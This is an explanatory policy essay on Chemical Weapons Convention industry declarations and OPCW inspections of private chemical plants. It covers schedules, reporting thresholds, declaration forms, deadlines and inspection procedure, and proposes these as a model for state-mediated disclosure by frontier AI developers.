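# Chemical Weapons Convention industry declarations as a model for private AI disclosure

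## Why one state wants to know what another state's companies are doing

The Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention) is a 1993 treaty, in force since April 1997, that bans chemical weapons. Each government that joins must collect data from certain chemical plants on its territory, including private ones, and report it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague. It must also let OPCW inspectors into the plants. Governments face a similar difficulty in learning about artificial intelligence (AI), because a few companies train the most capable models and hold most of the facts that a worried foreign government would want.

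In both fields, a government may fear what private firms in another country are doing. Unless those firms do business on its soil, it has no legal power to license them, demand their records or send inspectors. It can spy on them, with patchy results, or read what they choose to publish. Otherwise it has to ask the government that does have power over them, which may have reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting a national industry or hiding a military programme.

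### One chemical with two uses

Thiodiglycol shows why such fears are hard to settle. Textile makers use it to carry dye and soften fabric, and other manufacturers use it to make inks, photographic products, cosmetics and arthritis drugs, according to an OPCW brochure on traded chemicals (2022). It is also a precursor, or ingredient, for sulfur mustard, the blister agent better known as mustard gas. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) uses the pair to illustrate how the treaty's lists of chemicals relate to one another. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* applies the term "dual-use" to chemicals and equipment that have peaceful civilian uses but can also go into weapons. In the 1980s the trade press carried advertisements for thiodiglycol. The Christian Science Monitor's *Introducing THIODIGLYCOL a versatile product with a good balance of properties* (1988) reprinted one, commenting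 that the ready sale of such chemicals was a major obstacle to stopping the spread of chemical weapons.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) describes how Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, bought more than 1,100 metric tons of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan between April 1984 and August 1988 and supplied it to Iraq through companies in several countries. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian forces and civilians and against the Kurdish population of northern Iraq. The Court of Appeal in The Hague found that van Anraat had supplied at least 38 per cent of the thiodiglycol that Iraq obtained from 1980 to 1988, and that from 1985 Iraq depended on him completely for new supplies. In 2007 the court sentenced him to seventeen years in prison for complicity in war crimes.

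Iran had the most reason to worry about these sales, but it had no treaty under which it could ask the United States or Japan who was buying the chemical. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but not its manufacture or possession, and it set up no reporting system.

To deal with dual use, the Convention defines a chemical weapon by its intended purpose. Article II (OPCW, *Chemical Weapons Convention*) counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a purpose the treaty allows, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and holds them in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A tonne of thiodiglycol is therefore legal in a dye works but a chemical weapon if it is stored for making mustard gas. Laboratory analysis cannot tell the two cases apart, so distinguishing them depends mostly on commercial evidence: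 how much a plant makes or buys, what it turns the chemical into, and where the product goes. Companies hold this evidence, and some of it is confidential business information, which would harm them commercially if disclosed.

### The Convention's institutions

The Convention binds 193 states, called states parties. Four members of the United Nations remain outside it. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, notes that Israel has signed but not ratified the Convention, and that Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it.

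The same paper describes the three lists, or schedules, of chemicals that the treaty monitors most closely. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, such as sulfur mustard. Schedule 2, which includes thiodiglycol, covers chemicals that have some legitimate uses but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry does make in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make polyurethanes. States must also declare some plants that handle no scheduled chemicals, because their equipment may be capable of making weapons-related materials.

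Every state party belongs to the OPCW. The members meet each year in a conference and elect an Executive Council of 41 states, which supervises the work between meetings. The Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff, receives the declarations and employs the inspectors. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, including their own. By the end of August 2025, they had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries.

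Each state party must designate or create a National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW and with other states parties. Each state chooses the form its office takes. OPCW guidance on national implementation describes offices of one or two people inside a ministry for countries with little chemical industry, and stand-alone agencies for countries with a lot of it. The UK government keeps its National Authority in its energy department. Under India's proposal for its own, which the legal database Indian Kanoon reproduces, the office collects the data, makes the declarations, checks them for accuracy and completeness, negotiates the terms of inspection for particular sites, coordinates the inspections and protects confidential information.

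### From a company's books to a foreign ministry

A dye works that uses more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year exceeds the Convention's reporting threshold for that chemical. The Convention binds only states, so each state party must adopt a national law that requires companies to report. The company gives its figures to the National Authority. According to The Trench's *The OPCW and the industry*, an article on a disarmament website, the National Authority helps firms fill in the declarations and delivers them to the Technical Secretariat on time. The Secretariat, in The Hague, receives an industry declaration, which is a state's report on chemical activity and plants on its territory, so the government answers for the company's figures.

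The Secretariat shares only some of this data with other states parties. Under the treaty text that the OPCW publishes, they can ask it for a list of the declared Schedule 2 sites. For the dye works, the list would give the name, owner and address of the site, its main activities, the name of the chemical, and whether the plant produces, processes or consumes it. It would leave out the plant's capacity, the tonnage and the purposes for which it uses the chemical, all of which the Secretariat has. For sites that made a Schedule 2 chemical for weapons at any time since 1946, the list also gives capacity and the dates and quantities of the weapons production.

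The data remain subject to confidentiality rules when they are shared. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, states parties routinely receive the data they need "to be assured of the continued compliance with this Convention" by others, including declarations, within limits set elsewhere in the treaty. A government that receives such data must protect it at the confidentiality level the OPCW has assigned, and the OPCW may publish little beyond general information unless the state concerned consents. These rules still allow a government to share its own companies' confidential information. Under the United States Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the government will disclose confidential business information to the Secretariat or to other states parties in accordance with the Convention.

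This kind of arrangement is a state-mediated channel, in which a company's data reaches other states only through the company's own government. The dye works never reports to a foreign ministry and would not have to reply if one wrote to it. A state with doubts about the plant raises them with the government of the plant's country, which must answer within ten days. The concerned state can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit by OPCW inspectors to any site in the other country.

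The weak point of the channel is easy to see. The government that compiles the declaration is the same government that others may suspect.

### Reports, checks and reassurance

For that reason the Convention pairs declarations with verification, which checks whether what a state has reported is true. The OPCW uses the term to cover the assessment of declarations, regular inspections of declared sites, challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use.

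Syria is the standard warning against treating a declaration as if it were verified, although Syria's declaration covered weapons, not industry. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and in January 2016 the Secretariat verified that all of the declared weapons were gone. But the Secretariat could never verify that the declaration had been accurate and complete. It also documented numerous uses of chemical weapons in the country after 2013 and attributed some of them to the Syrian armed forces. The OPCW now states that the former authorities kept trying to mislead it.

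A state hopes other states' declarations, and the checks on them, will provide interstate reassurance, which is evidence that makes it more confident that another state is not doing something it fears. A declaration alone provides a little, because a government that lies in one makes specific claims that an inspector, a defector or a spy may later disprove. An inspection provides more if it has a real chance of catching a lie.

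How much of this information a foreign government receives depends on the Technical Secretariat. The government sees a short list of sites and has to trust the Secretariat about the tonnages. The Secretariat must also inform the Executive Council of any doubts about compliance that it has been unable to resolve with the state concerned. The absence of such a notice is therefore some evidence of compliance, but how strong it is depends on how likely the Secretariat is to notice a problem.

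### What a foreign government might want to know about AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are the counterparts of the dye works. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI, one of these developers, held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. Confidence-building measures are steps that reduce uncertainty between states, such as crisis hotlines or the exchange of data on troop movements. The participants saw that AI would complicate the usual practice because most developers of large models are not governments. Measures meant to reassure states would therefore have to involve companies.

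The facts most likely to interest another state seem to be those about training compute, capabilities, safeguards and incidents. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be many billions, to improve its outputs, and every adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. A company can calculate the total from its own records by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each chip actually performs per second and by the length of the training run in seconds. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second for a hundred days, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

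Compute resembles tonnage in that it is a single number, depends on physical equipment and indicates the scale of the activity. But it is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, so a foreign government would also need to know about capabilities and safeguards. In an example from Shoker and colleagues, a model's ability to generate information about nuclear physics is a capability, and its refusal to give specific details about building a bomb is a safeguard. Incidents are cases in which something went wrong, for instance because a system malfunctioned or someone misused or stole it. The workshop proposed sharing information about incidents, among other measures. The evidence on compute, capabilities, safeguards and incidents is largely in the developers' own logs, test results and internal reports, though some governments now require parts of it by law.

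A government that has such data may not want to share it. Shoker and colleagues observed that states are often reluctant to enter security agreements that require much transparency about national capabilities. They thought states could avoid this problem with AI by cooperating on safety research while keeping performance research to themselves, because the two are separate pursuits. This is plausible for testing methods but less so for test results, since a candid account of a safeguard tends to reveal what the model could do without it.

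### The question and the evidence for an answer

States could use parts of the chemical declaration system for AI without adopting all of it. A state could require its developers to report to a national office and send nothing abroad. Several states could exchange declarations without admitting inspectors, or they could let an international secretariat hold detailed data while each government saw only a short list. The Convention defines what states fear, which is that someone is making or keeping chemical weapons, and the contents of a declaration follow from that definition. States that wanted AI declarations would likewise have to agree on what they were worried about before they could decide what to ask for.

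The evidence varies in strength. The Convention's text establishes what states have promised to report and what they may withhold, but not whether they comply. Trial inspections and the history of negotiations help explain why some companies accepted inspection while others fought it, and national laws show how governments compel unwilling companies. The OPCW's operating record since 1997 is the best evidence of how declarations and inspections work in practice, but nobody can count the violations the OPCW missed. The AI disclosure rules in force in 2026 show what developers already hand over and to whom, but the designs for international AI declarations are still proposals. Applying the chemical model to AI is an argument from analogy, and it is only as strong as the similarity between a chemical plant and an AI developer in the respects that matter for reporting and inspection.

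## What chemical companies report and how it becomes a state's declaration

Article VI of the Convention recognises each state party's right to make, hold, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, and obliges the state to ensure that nobody under its jurisdiction uses them for anything else. This duty covers every toxic chemical and precursor, whether or not the treaty lists it, but the duty to report is narrower. A state must declare, and open to verification, the chemicals on the treaty's three schedules, the plants that handle them in more than set amounts, and some other organic chemical plants. Parts VI to IX of the Verification Annex, the treaty's technical supplement, set out the details, with one Part for each kind of plant.

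These provisions show how much disclosure governments would accept for their own industries. Later decisions by the annual conference of members show how states filled gaps in the original text. Neither is evidence that a particular owner told the government about a plant, or that the government passed the figure on.

The duties are lighter for more ordinary chemicals. Under the treaty text published by the OPCW, Schedule 1 facilities face systematic inspection and monitoring by on-site instruments, while Schedule 2 and 3 plants face "data monitoring and on-site verification". Other chemical plants face "eventual" verification, and inspections were not to start until the fourth year after the treaty entered into force. Article VI also requires the Secretariat to avoid undue intrusion into legitimate chemical activity, and states must not apply the article in a way that hampers economic or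 technological development.

### Which plants a state must declare

Whether a plant must be declared depends on what it does with a chemical. Article II defines production as forming a chemical through a reaction. Processing means a physical step, such as purifying or mixing, that leaves the chemical unchanged. Consumption means converting it into a different chemical. A firm that blends thiodiglycol into a dyeing product is processing it, while a firm that reacts it to make an ink ingredient is consuming it.

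Most categories have two thresholds. The state must declare a site that exceeds the lower one, and a site that exceeds the higher one is also open to routine inspection. The amounts below come from Parts VI to IX. Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals in part A and precursors in part B, and an asterisk in part A marks the incapacitating agent BZ.

| Category | The state must declare a site that | Inspectors may routinely visit a site that | Years that count |
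|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, main small-scale facility | makes any amount | makes any amount | Every year of operation |
| Schedule 1, one extra facility for protective work | makes any amount (limit 10 kg a year) | makes any amount | Every year of operation |
| Schedule 1, research, medical or pharmaceutical facility | makes more than 100 g a year (limit 10 kg) | makes more than 100 g a year | Every year of operation |
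| Schedule 2A with asterisk | makes, processes or consumes more than 1 kg | does so with more than 10 kg | Any of the past three, or the next |
| Other Schedule 2A | makes, processes or consumes more than 100 kg | does so with more than 1 tonne | Any of the past three, or the next |
| Schedule 2B | makes, processes or consumes more than 1 tonne | does so with more than 10 tonnes | Any of the past three, or the next |
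| Schedule 3 | makes more than 30 tonnes | makes more than 200 tonnes | The past one or the next |
| Other facilities, all unscheduled organic chemicals together | makes more than 200 tonnes | makes more than 200 tonnes | The past one |
| Other facilities, one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | has a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes | has a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes | The past one |

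A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It must normally make them in a single small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt from both declaration and inspection. Every other permitted facility is open to inspection, with no separate threshold for inspection.

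India's National Authority, the NACWC, describes the inspection thresholds as generally ten times the declaration thresholds. That ratio holds for Schedule 2, but for Schedule 3 it is less than seven. For unscheduled organic chemicals, the thresholds are the same, so a plant site that makes more than 200 tonnes becomes both declarable and inspectable.

Under Schedule 3, a plant is declared only if it produces the listed chemicals. A factory that buys phosgene to make ingredients for polyurethane does not have to appear in the Schedule 3 declaration, however much phosgene it uses. The treaty's negotiators apparently chose to monitor these bulk chemicals where they are made and where they cross borders, and to leave out the many factories that use them.

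The last two rows of the table cover what the treaty calls other chemical production facilities. These facilities make "discrete organic chemicals", a class that includes nearly all identifiable carbon compounds. The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine because these elements are found in nerve agents and mustard gas. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons are exempt, and the first conference of members decided in 1997 to exclude polymers too.

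The Convention's original text exempts mixtures with a "low concentration" of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical but gives no figure. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), a non-binding guide for National Authorities that the organisation revised in January 2022, records the limits that states later agreed. In 2000 they agreed to exempt mixtures containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical. They did not settle the rule for Schedule 2A chemicals until 2009, when they agreed to exempt mixtures containing 1 per cent or less, and those containing between 1 and 10 per cent if the yearly amount of the chemical stays below the inspection threshold.

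### What a declaration contains

The Schedule 2 declaration is the most detailed one that ordinary companies encounter. Part VII of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, divides it into facts about the site, each plant on the site and each chemical.

The state gives the site's name, its owner or operator, its exact location and address, and the number of Schedule 3 plants declared there. For each plant, the state gives the name, operator, building number and main activities. It also states whether the plant makes, processes or consumes the chemical, whether the plant does only this work, and whether it does anything else with the chemical, such as storing it.

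If the plant makes the chemical, the state must also declare the plant's production capacity, which is the most it could make in a year with the process it actually uses. This figure comes from test runs or, if there are none, from the designers' calculations. When a plant can make several products, the OPCW has states calculate capacity as if the plant made only the declared chemical all year. Declared capacity may therefore be far above actual output.

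The state then identifies the chemical by its systematic name, the trade name the plant uses, its structural formula and its Chemical Abstracts Service registry number. It declares how much the site made, processed, consumed, imported and exported during the year, and must explain the purpose. If the site used the chemical itself, the state gives the type of product it made. If the site sold the chemical domestically, the state indicates whether the buyer was another industrial firm, a trader or someone else. If the site exported it directly, the state names the destination countries.

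States declare Schedule 2 quantities to three figures. In an example from the OPCW handbook, a site processed 5.24 tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical in its main plant and 139 kilograms in a pilot plant, a total of 5.379 tonnes, which the state declares as 5.38. The site also exported 1.902 tonnes of a mixture that was half Schedule 2B chemical, so the declared export is 0.951 tonnes. It had bought 10 tonnes of the chemical from a local trader, but the site's declared import is zero because the trader was the one who imported it. Someone who read only the site declaration would not learn that the chemical came from abroad.

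For Schedule 3, the state gives the site, the owner, the plant, its main activities, the chemical and the purpose of production, but not the capacity. It declares the amount only as one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000. The boundary at 200 tonnes is also the inspection threshold, so the range shows whether inspectors may visit the plant but not its exact output. The higher ranges give less detail, and a plant could go from 11,000 tonnes to 99,000 without any change in its declared range.

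Declarations of other chemical production facilities contain even less detail. They give the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and total output in one of three ranges (under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000, or more). They also give a separate range for each plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine chemical. The state does not have to name any chemicals. The OPCW acknowledges that, with so little information, the Secretariat often discovers only during an inspection that a site did not need to be declared.

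These three kinds of declaration leave out some of the most valuable commercial information. They have no fields for the reaction route, catalysts, temperatures, yields, costs or prices. A Schedule 2 declaration distinguishes industrial buyers from traders but does not name the customer. In 2003, states agreed that production of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals includes associated steps such as distillation and purification, but that nobody has to declare the exact nature of those steps.

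Schedule 1 is the exception, because the state must give the Secretariat a detailed technical description of the facility. For the main small-scale facility, this includes an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams. The state must declare the production methods used there and at the extra facility for protective work. It also reports the precursors used, the largest amount stored during the year, and the quantity, recipient and purpose of each shipment. Governments evidently found this much disclosure tolerable for a handful of small facilities that they had to approve themselves, but they did not accept it for commercial plants.

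The state must also calculate national totals. For each Schedule 2 chemical, it adds up the amounts made, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and breaks down the imports and exports by partner country. For Schedule 3, it totals only production, imports and exports. Thresholds apply here too, so the state need not declare a few grams imported for research. When a year's total trade is above the threshold but trade with one partner is below it, the state may write "less than 1 tonne" or the equivalent for that partner.

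These totals cover businesses that the site declarations miss. A trader who imports thiodiglycol and resells it unprocessed has no plant to declare, but the shipments count toward the national figures. The importing and exporting countries both report the same trade, so the Secretariat can compare their figures, which often disagree. In the 1980s, such a rule would have required the United States and Japan to declare how much thiodiglycol they exported and to which countries. It might not have revealed Iraq as the customer, because van Anraat worked through companies in several countries and exporters report only the destinations they know about.

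### Two reports a year, and reports of nothing

A state that joins the Convention has 30 days to submit its initial declaration, which for Schedule 2 plant sites covers each of the previous three calendar years. It must also declare every site that has made a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical for weapons since 1946, whatever the quantity. After that, it submits a forecast before each year and a report on what actually happened once the year ends.

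The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) gives the dates for a recent cycle. States had to forecast their 2026 activity at Schedule 1 facilities by 2 October 2025, and at Schedule 2 and 3 plant sites by 1 November 2025. They had to declare what all plants had done in 2025 by 31 March 2026. Other chemical production facilities appear only in the March declaration because states do not have to forecast their activity.

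A Schedule 2 forecast includes the periods when the company expects the plant to work with the chemical, at least to the nearest quarter, which helps the Secretariat plan inspections. The state must declare any activity added after the forecast at least five days before it begins. This rule covers a newly declarable plant, a new chemical at a declared plant, an extra period of work and any increase in the forecast Schedule 2 quantity. For Schedule 3, the state must report a larger quantity only if it moves the plant into a higher range or across a threshold. States do not have to correct a forecast when a plant makes less than they declared.

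Some states with nothing to report submit a nil declaration. Armenia, Liechtenstein, Maldives, Mauritania, Mongolia and Namibia did so for 2025 by the March deadline. By 31 March 2026 the OPCW had received declarations for 2024 from 90 states with activity to report and nil declarations from 11. The other 92 members had sent nothing. Many of them probably had nothing to declare, but without a nil declaration they look the same as states that failed to check.

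If a previously declared plant disappears from a state's forms, the Secretariat cannot know whether the plant has fallen below the declaration threshold or an official has forgotten it. A Schedule 2 site remains declarable until it has spent three full calendar years below the threshold, so its government must keep submitting nil declarations after the work stops. For other chemical production facilities, the Secretariat assumes that nothing has changed unless the state reports otherwise, and keeps the site on its list. The OPCW now encourages states to replace the whole list every year, and most do.

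### From the company to The Hague

The OPCW's guidelines on trade and production figures cover how states report data but expressly let them decide how to collect it, so national law determines the form companies fill in and the penalties for ignoring it. The government must meet the October, November and March deadlines, so it needs the companies' figures before then.

The National Authority then transfers the company's answers to the OPCW's standard forms, with separate forms for the site, each plant and its capacity, and each chemical. Officials use common codes for countries, product groups and main activities. The OPCW also recommends giving each site a permanent code, so that an old plant isn't mistaken for a new one when its name or owner changes. Officials mark how confidential each field is. The site declarations still identify the company, but the national totals combine its figures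 with those of other companies.

States mainly use two electronic systems to prepare and submit their declarations. The Electronic Declaration Information System (EDIS), which the Secretariat released in February 2020, is a web application for preparing declarations. Companies can use it to send data to their National Authority, which can use it to assemble and encrypt the state's declaration. States then send the finished declaration to the Secretariat through the Secure Information Exchange (SIX), in service since July 2014. Governments that do not use SIX must have an official representative hand over confidential material, but they may send unclassified documents by post or email.

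States may still submit declarations on paper, and if a state submits both a paper and an electronic version, the paper version prevails. The handbook still includes instructions on margins, paper weight and avoiding red paper, which scans badly. These details reflect the need for the system to work for the smallest National Authorities as well as the largest.

When the declaration arrives, the Secretariat checks it for errors and gaps and works out which sites are inspectable. It sends any questions to the government, which then has to ask the company. Under a 2004 Executive Council decision, states should send at least an initial response within 90 days. If a state doesn't respond in that time, and the missing information prevents the Secretariat from determining whether a site is open to inspection, the Secretariat informs the Council. This gives the Secretariat some leverage over an unresponsive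 government, but none over the company.

Other governments can request lists of the declared sites. For Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants, as for Schedule 2, these lists include only some of the declared information. They give names, owners, addresses and main activities, and for Schedule 3 they also name the chemical. They leave out even the broad production ranges.

### A plant that grows from 8 tonnes to 12

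Suppose a company makes 8 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year at one plant and sells all of it to textile firms in the same country. Thiodiglycol is a Schedule 2B chemical, so the plant's output is above the one-tonne threshold for declaration but below the ten-tonne threshold for inspection. The company plans to make 12 tonnes in 2027.

Until then the owner reports to the National Authority twice a year. In the autumn it reports how much it expects to make in the coming year and in which quarters. In the winter it reports how much it made, the plant's capacity and the type of buyer. The government enters 8.00 tonnes on the chemical's form, with zeros for processing, consumption, imports and exports, and adds the 8 tonnes to the national production total. The OPCW checks the declaration and includes the site in the list that other states can request, but it has no right to inspect the plant routinely.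 Unless another state demands a challenge inspection, the only outsiders who might check the 8-tonne figure are officials of the plant's own government.

The expansion changes this before production rises. The owner must inform the National Authority in time for the forecast due on 1 November 2026, in which the government must declare 12.0 tonnes for 2027 and the plant's new capacity. Because the inspection threshold applies to expected as well as past production, the forecast alone makes the site inspectable. In March 2027 the government still declares 8.00 tonnes for 2026. It declares the 12 tonnes actually made in 2027 in early 2028.

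The OPCW must now give the site an initial inspection. Part VII sets a limit of one year after a site's production "is first declared". The government first declared this plant when it was making 8 tonnes, so on a literal reading the deadline may have passed years ago. It is more sensible to count the year from the declaration that took the plant above ten tonnes, but the text is not explicit about this. The owner has to prepare for the visit, and the government has to receive the inspectors and give them access. The government and the OPCW then conclude a facility agreement for later inspections unless both consider it unnecessary. The OPCW decides how often to return based on the risk the plant poses, up to two routine inspections a year.

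The timing is tighter if the owner has not planned ahead. Suppose the government forecast 8.00 tonnes for 2027 and a large order arrives in May. The government must declare the increase at least five days before the extra production starts, so the owner has to contact the National Authority earlier than that. If the owner ran the extra batches first and reported them the following winter, the state would breach its obligations even if every figure it submitted was correct.

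The thresholds count only the weight of the chemical itself, not the whole solution. In one of the handbook's examples, 12 tonnes of a 65 per cent solution of a Schedule 2B chemical counts as 7.80 tonnes, so this site would not be subject to routine inspection. If the company made 6 tonnes in each of two plants on the same site, neither plant would exceed ten tonnes alone, though together they would. The OPCW asks governments to point out such cases when they submit the declaration.

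If the plant makes 12 tonnes in 2027 and returns to 8 in 2028, it stays open to inspection until the end of 2030, because the rule counts production in any of the previous three calendar years. From 2031, its government would still declare the 8 tonnes, but inspectors could no longer make routine visits.

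## How inspectors check a private plant while protecting its trade secrets

The thiodiglycol plant that grew from 8 tonnes a year to 12 is now subject to inspection. Inspectors have to find out whether its declared figures are right, and whether anyone there is making chemical weapons or diverting thiodiglycol to someone who does. An owner with nothing to hide on either count may still not want to reveal the plant's operating temperatures or its customer list. The same document often contains both what inspectors need and what the owner wants to protect. An invoice that shows where a tonne went, for example, also shows the buyer and the price. The Convention lets inspectors see a good deal on the site but restricts what they may write down, carry away and pass on.

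The treaty fixes the inspectors' rights, and national guides describe how visits usually go. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the UK National Authority wrote for firms that expect a visit, is one of the most practical. Britain receives about ten inspections a year and reports few problems, so the guide shows how the system works when the host cooperates.

### From selection to the factory gate

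The Secretariat chooses which Schedule 2 sites to inspect based on risk. *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* (Part VII of the Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) lists criteria that include the toxicity of the chemicals and their end-products, the amounts usually stored, the plant's capacity, and how easily the owner could convert the site to weapons work. Nobody should be able to predict exactly when an inspection will happen. Inspectors visit British Schedule 2 sites every three or four years on average.

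The Secretariat selects Schedule 3 plants for inspection by a weighted random draw, for which it may use software. *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* (Part VIII), on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets two weighting factors: a fair spread of inspections across regions and what the Secretariat knows about each plant. *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* (Part IX), on the same site, keeps both factors and adds proposals from other states.

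The draw relies on declarations that can be out of date. On its *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* page, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asks makers of unscheduled organic chemicals to report by 14 December 2026 if their output for the year will not exceed 200 tonnes. Without that notice, inspectors might visit such a site in the first three months of 2027, before the United States has declared its 2026 figures.

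For a Schedule 2 site, the OPCW must notify the government at least 48 hours before the team reaches the plant. The notice names the site and the inspectors, and the government must acknowledge it within one hour. In the UK, the National Authority (UKNA) phones the company as soon as it receives the notice, then confirms the details in writing.

Under the general rules in Part II of the Verification Annex, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces on its website, a state may refuse, without giving a reason, any inspector the Secretariat proposes. It may also withdraw its acceptance later, which takes effect after 30 days. Once it has notice of an inspection, it may not seek to remove anyone from the team, so a government that fears industrial espionage has to object before then.

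The team usually has two to four members. They travel on United Nations passports and fly to an airport designated by the government. The team leader hands over the inspection mandate, a set of instructions signed by the OPCW's Director-General. Officials check the names and passports and compare the equipment, which arrives in sealed bags, with an approved list. The government must get the team to the plant within 12 hours of its arrival in the country.

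Escorts from the inspected country's government accompany the inspectors. In Britain they are usually two officials from the energy department and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. UKNA describes their job as satisfying the team's legitimate requests, protecting company secrets and keeping the team within the bounds of the Convention. NACWC's *Chemical Industry Inspections*, an Indian training manual for escorts, adds that escorts may observe everything the inspectors do and ask for copies of the data they gather about the plant.

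### Inside the plant

At the site, a company representative briefs the inspectors, usually for one hour and for no more than three. The briefing matters because the declaration leaves out the plant's processes, so the inspectors arrive knowing almost nothing about them. The representative explains the site's history and layout, where the declared chemical is made and in what amounts, which other scheduled chemicals are on the premises, and what the company considers confidential. The company also provides a lockable room, which the inspectors seal whenever they leave it.

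The team may tour the plant before it settles on an inspection plan, which it discusses with the escorts and the company. Inspectors then follow the chemical through the plant. The treaty's list of places to inspect starts where raw materials arrive, then covers the feed lines, reaction vessels, storage, waste treatment and the area for substandard product. For the reaction vessels, it mentions only the "external aspect". Inspectors may question staff but do not operate equipment. If they want a stock measured, an employee measures it while they watch.

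UKNA warns companies that inspectors also ask to see disused plants, workshops, laboratories, fire stations and first-aid rooms, because these may show whether staff are taking precautions against something more dangerous than the declared chemical. The team looks for special detectors and air filtration, and asks what medicines the first-aiders keep. For example, a factory that makes only dye ingredients would need to explain a stock of nerve-agent antidotes.

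After walking through a Schedule 2 site, the team checks the site's declarations for the previous three calendar years and its records for the current year to date. The main method is a mass balance, which compares the amount of the chemical that entered or was made at the site with the amount that left, was used up or remains.

Suppose the thiodiglycol plant began 2027 with 0.6 tonnes in stock and made 12.0 tonnes, for a total of 12.6. Invoices show sales of 11.8 tonnes, waste records account for 0.1, and the year-end stock count was 0.7. These also add up to 12.6, so the books balance. If the invoices covered only 9.8 tonnes, the company would have to explain what happened to the missing 2 tonnes. Purchases of raw materials provide a second check, because a plant that bought enough for 15 tonnes has probably made more than 12.

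A company that forged all its records consistently could pass this test, though it would also have to falsify stock counts and delivery notes, and its suppliers and customers would hold copies of some of the originals. The larger gap is that a routine inspection covers only the declared site. The team can confirm that 11.8 tonnes went to named buyers but cannot visit those buyers to see what they did with it. Inspectors at an American or Japanese supplier in the 1980s might have found valid invoices to van Anraat's intermediaries.

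Sampling is the most intrusive step, and it is uncommon. Part VII states that sampling and analysis "shall be undertaken" at Schedule 2 sites to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but UKNA describes it as an occasional tool, used mostly at those sites. It tells firms that two extra inspectors usually come when sampling is planned. If the parties have agreed, plant staff take the samples while inspectors and escorts watch. The team then analyses them with its own equipment, ideally in a laboratory of about 20 square metres at or near the plant. If that is impossible, the British practice is to find another laboratory nearby, and to send samples to an OPCW-designated laboratory only as a last resort and with UKNA's agreement.

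### Findings and discrepancies

The inspectors write up their preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing the inspection and go through them with the escorts and the company. UKNA and the company can correct mistakes and point out commercially sensitive passages before the head of the team signs. The government's representative countersigns to acknowledge the contents and may attach comments. Before the team leaves, UKNA checks that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are not taking any documents away without the company's full consent.

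The treaty requires a final report within ten days, although UKNA tells firms to expect it in about two weeks. The report may contain only facts relevant to compliance and a description of how well the government cooperated. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may attach their own observations. The report goes to the inspected government, which may comment, and UKNA passes a copy to the company.

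Small errors are common. According to UKNA, the OPCW marks them in three ways:

- "Gather further information" covers minor differences, such as an outdated owner's name or the wrong number of plants. The company normally corrects them in its next declaration.
- An "issue requiring further attention" is a serious omission or inaccuracy, such as an undeclared plant or a badly wrong production figure. The government may have to correct and resubmit past declarations.
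- An "uncertainty" means that the team could not balance the books because records were missing or withheld, or could not rule out Schedule 1 chemicals because it did not get enough access.

Uncertainties are very rare, and UKNA warns that recording one suggests to all other states that the inspected state is not complying. This puts pressure on its government to produce the records, even though the inspectors have found no weapon.

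### How the rules differ between kinds of plant

Inspections, like declarations, are lighter for more ordinary chemicals. The table gives the rules in Parts VII to IX. The time limits on inspections do not include the briefings before and after.

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other chemical production facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of site | By risk | Weighted random draw | Weighted random draw |
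| Minimum notice before the team reaches the site | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum duration, unless both sides extend it | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Aims | Confirm declared quantities; confirm absence of Schedule 1 chemicals; check for diversion | Confirm that activities match the declaration; confirm absence of Schedule 1 chemicals | Same as Schedule 3 |
| Access to records | Required, as appropriate | If both sides agree that it will help | If both sides agree that it will help |
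| Access to the rest of the site | Under the facility agreement or managed access | As both sides agree | As both sides agree |
| Facility agreement | Yes, unless both sides consider it unnecessary | Only if the state asks | Only if the state asks |
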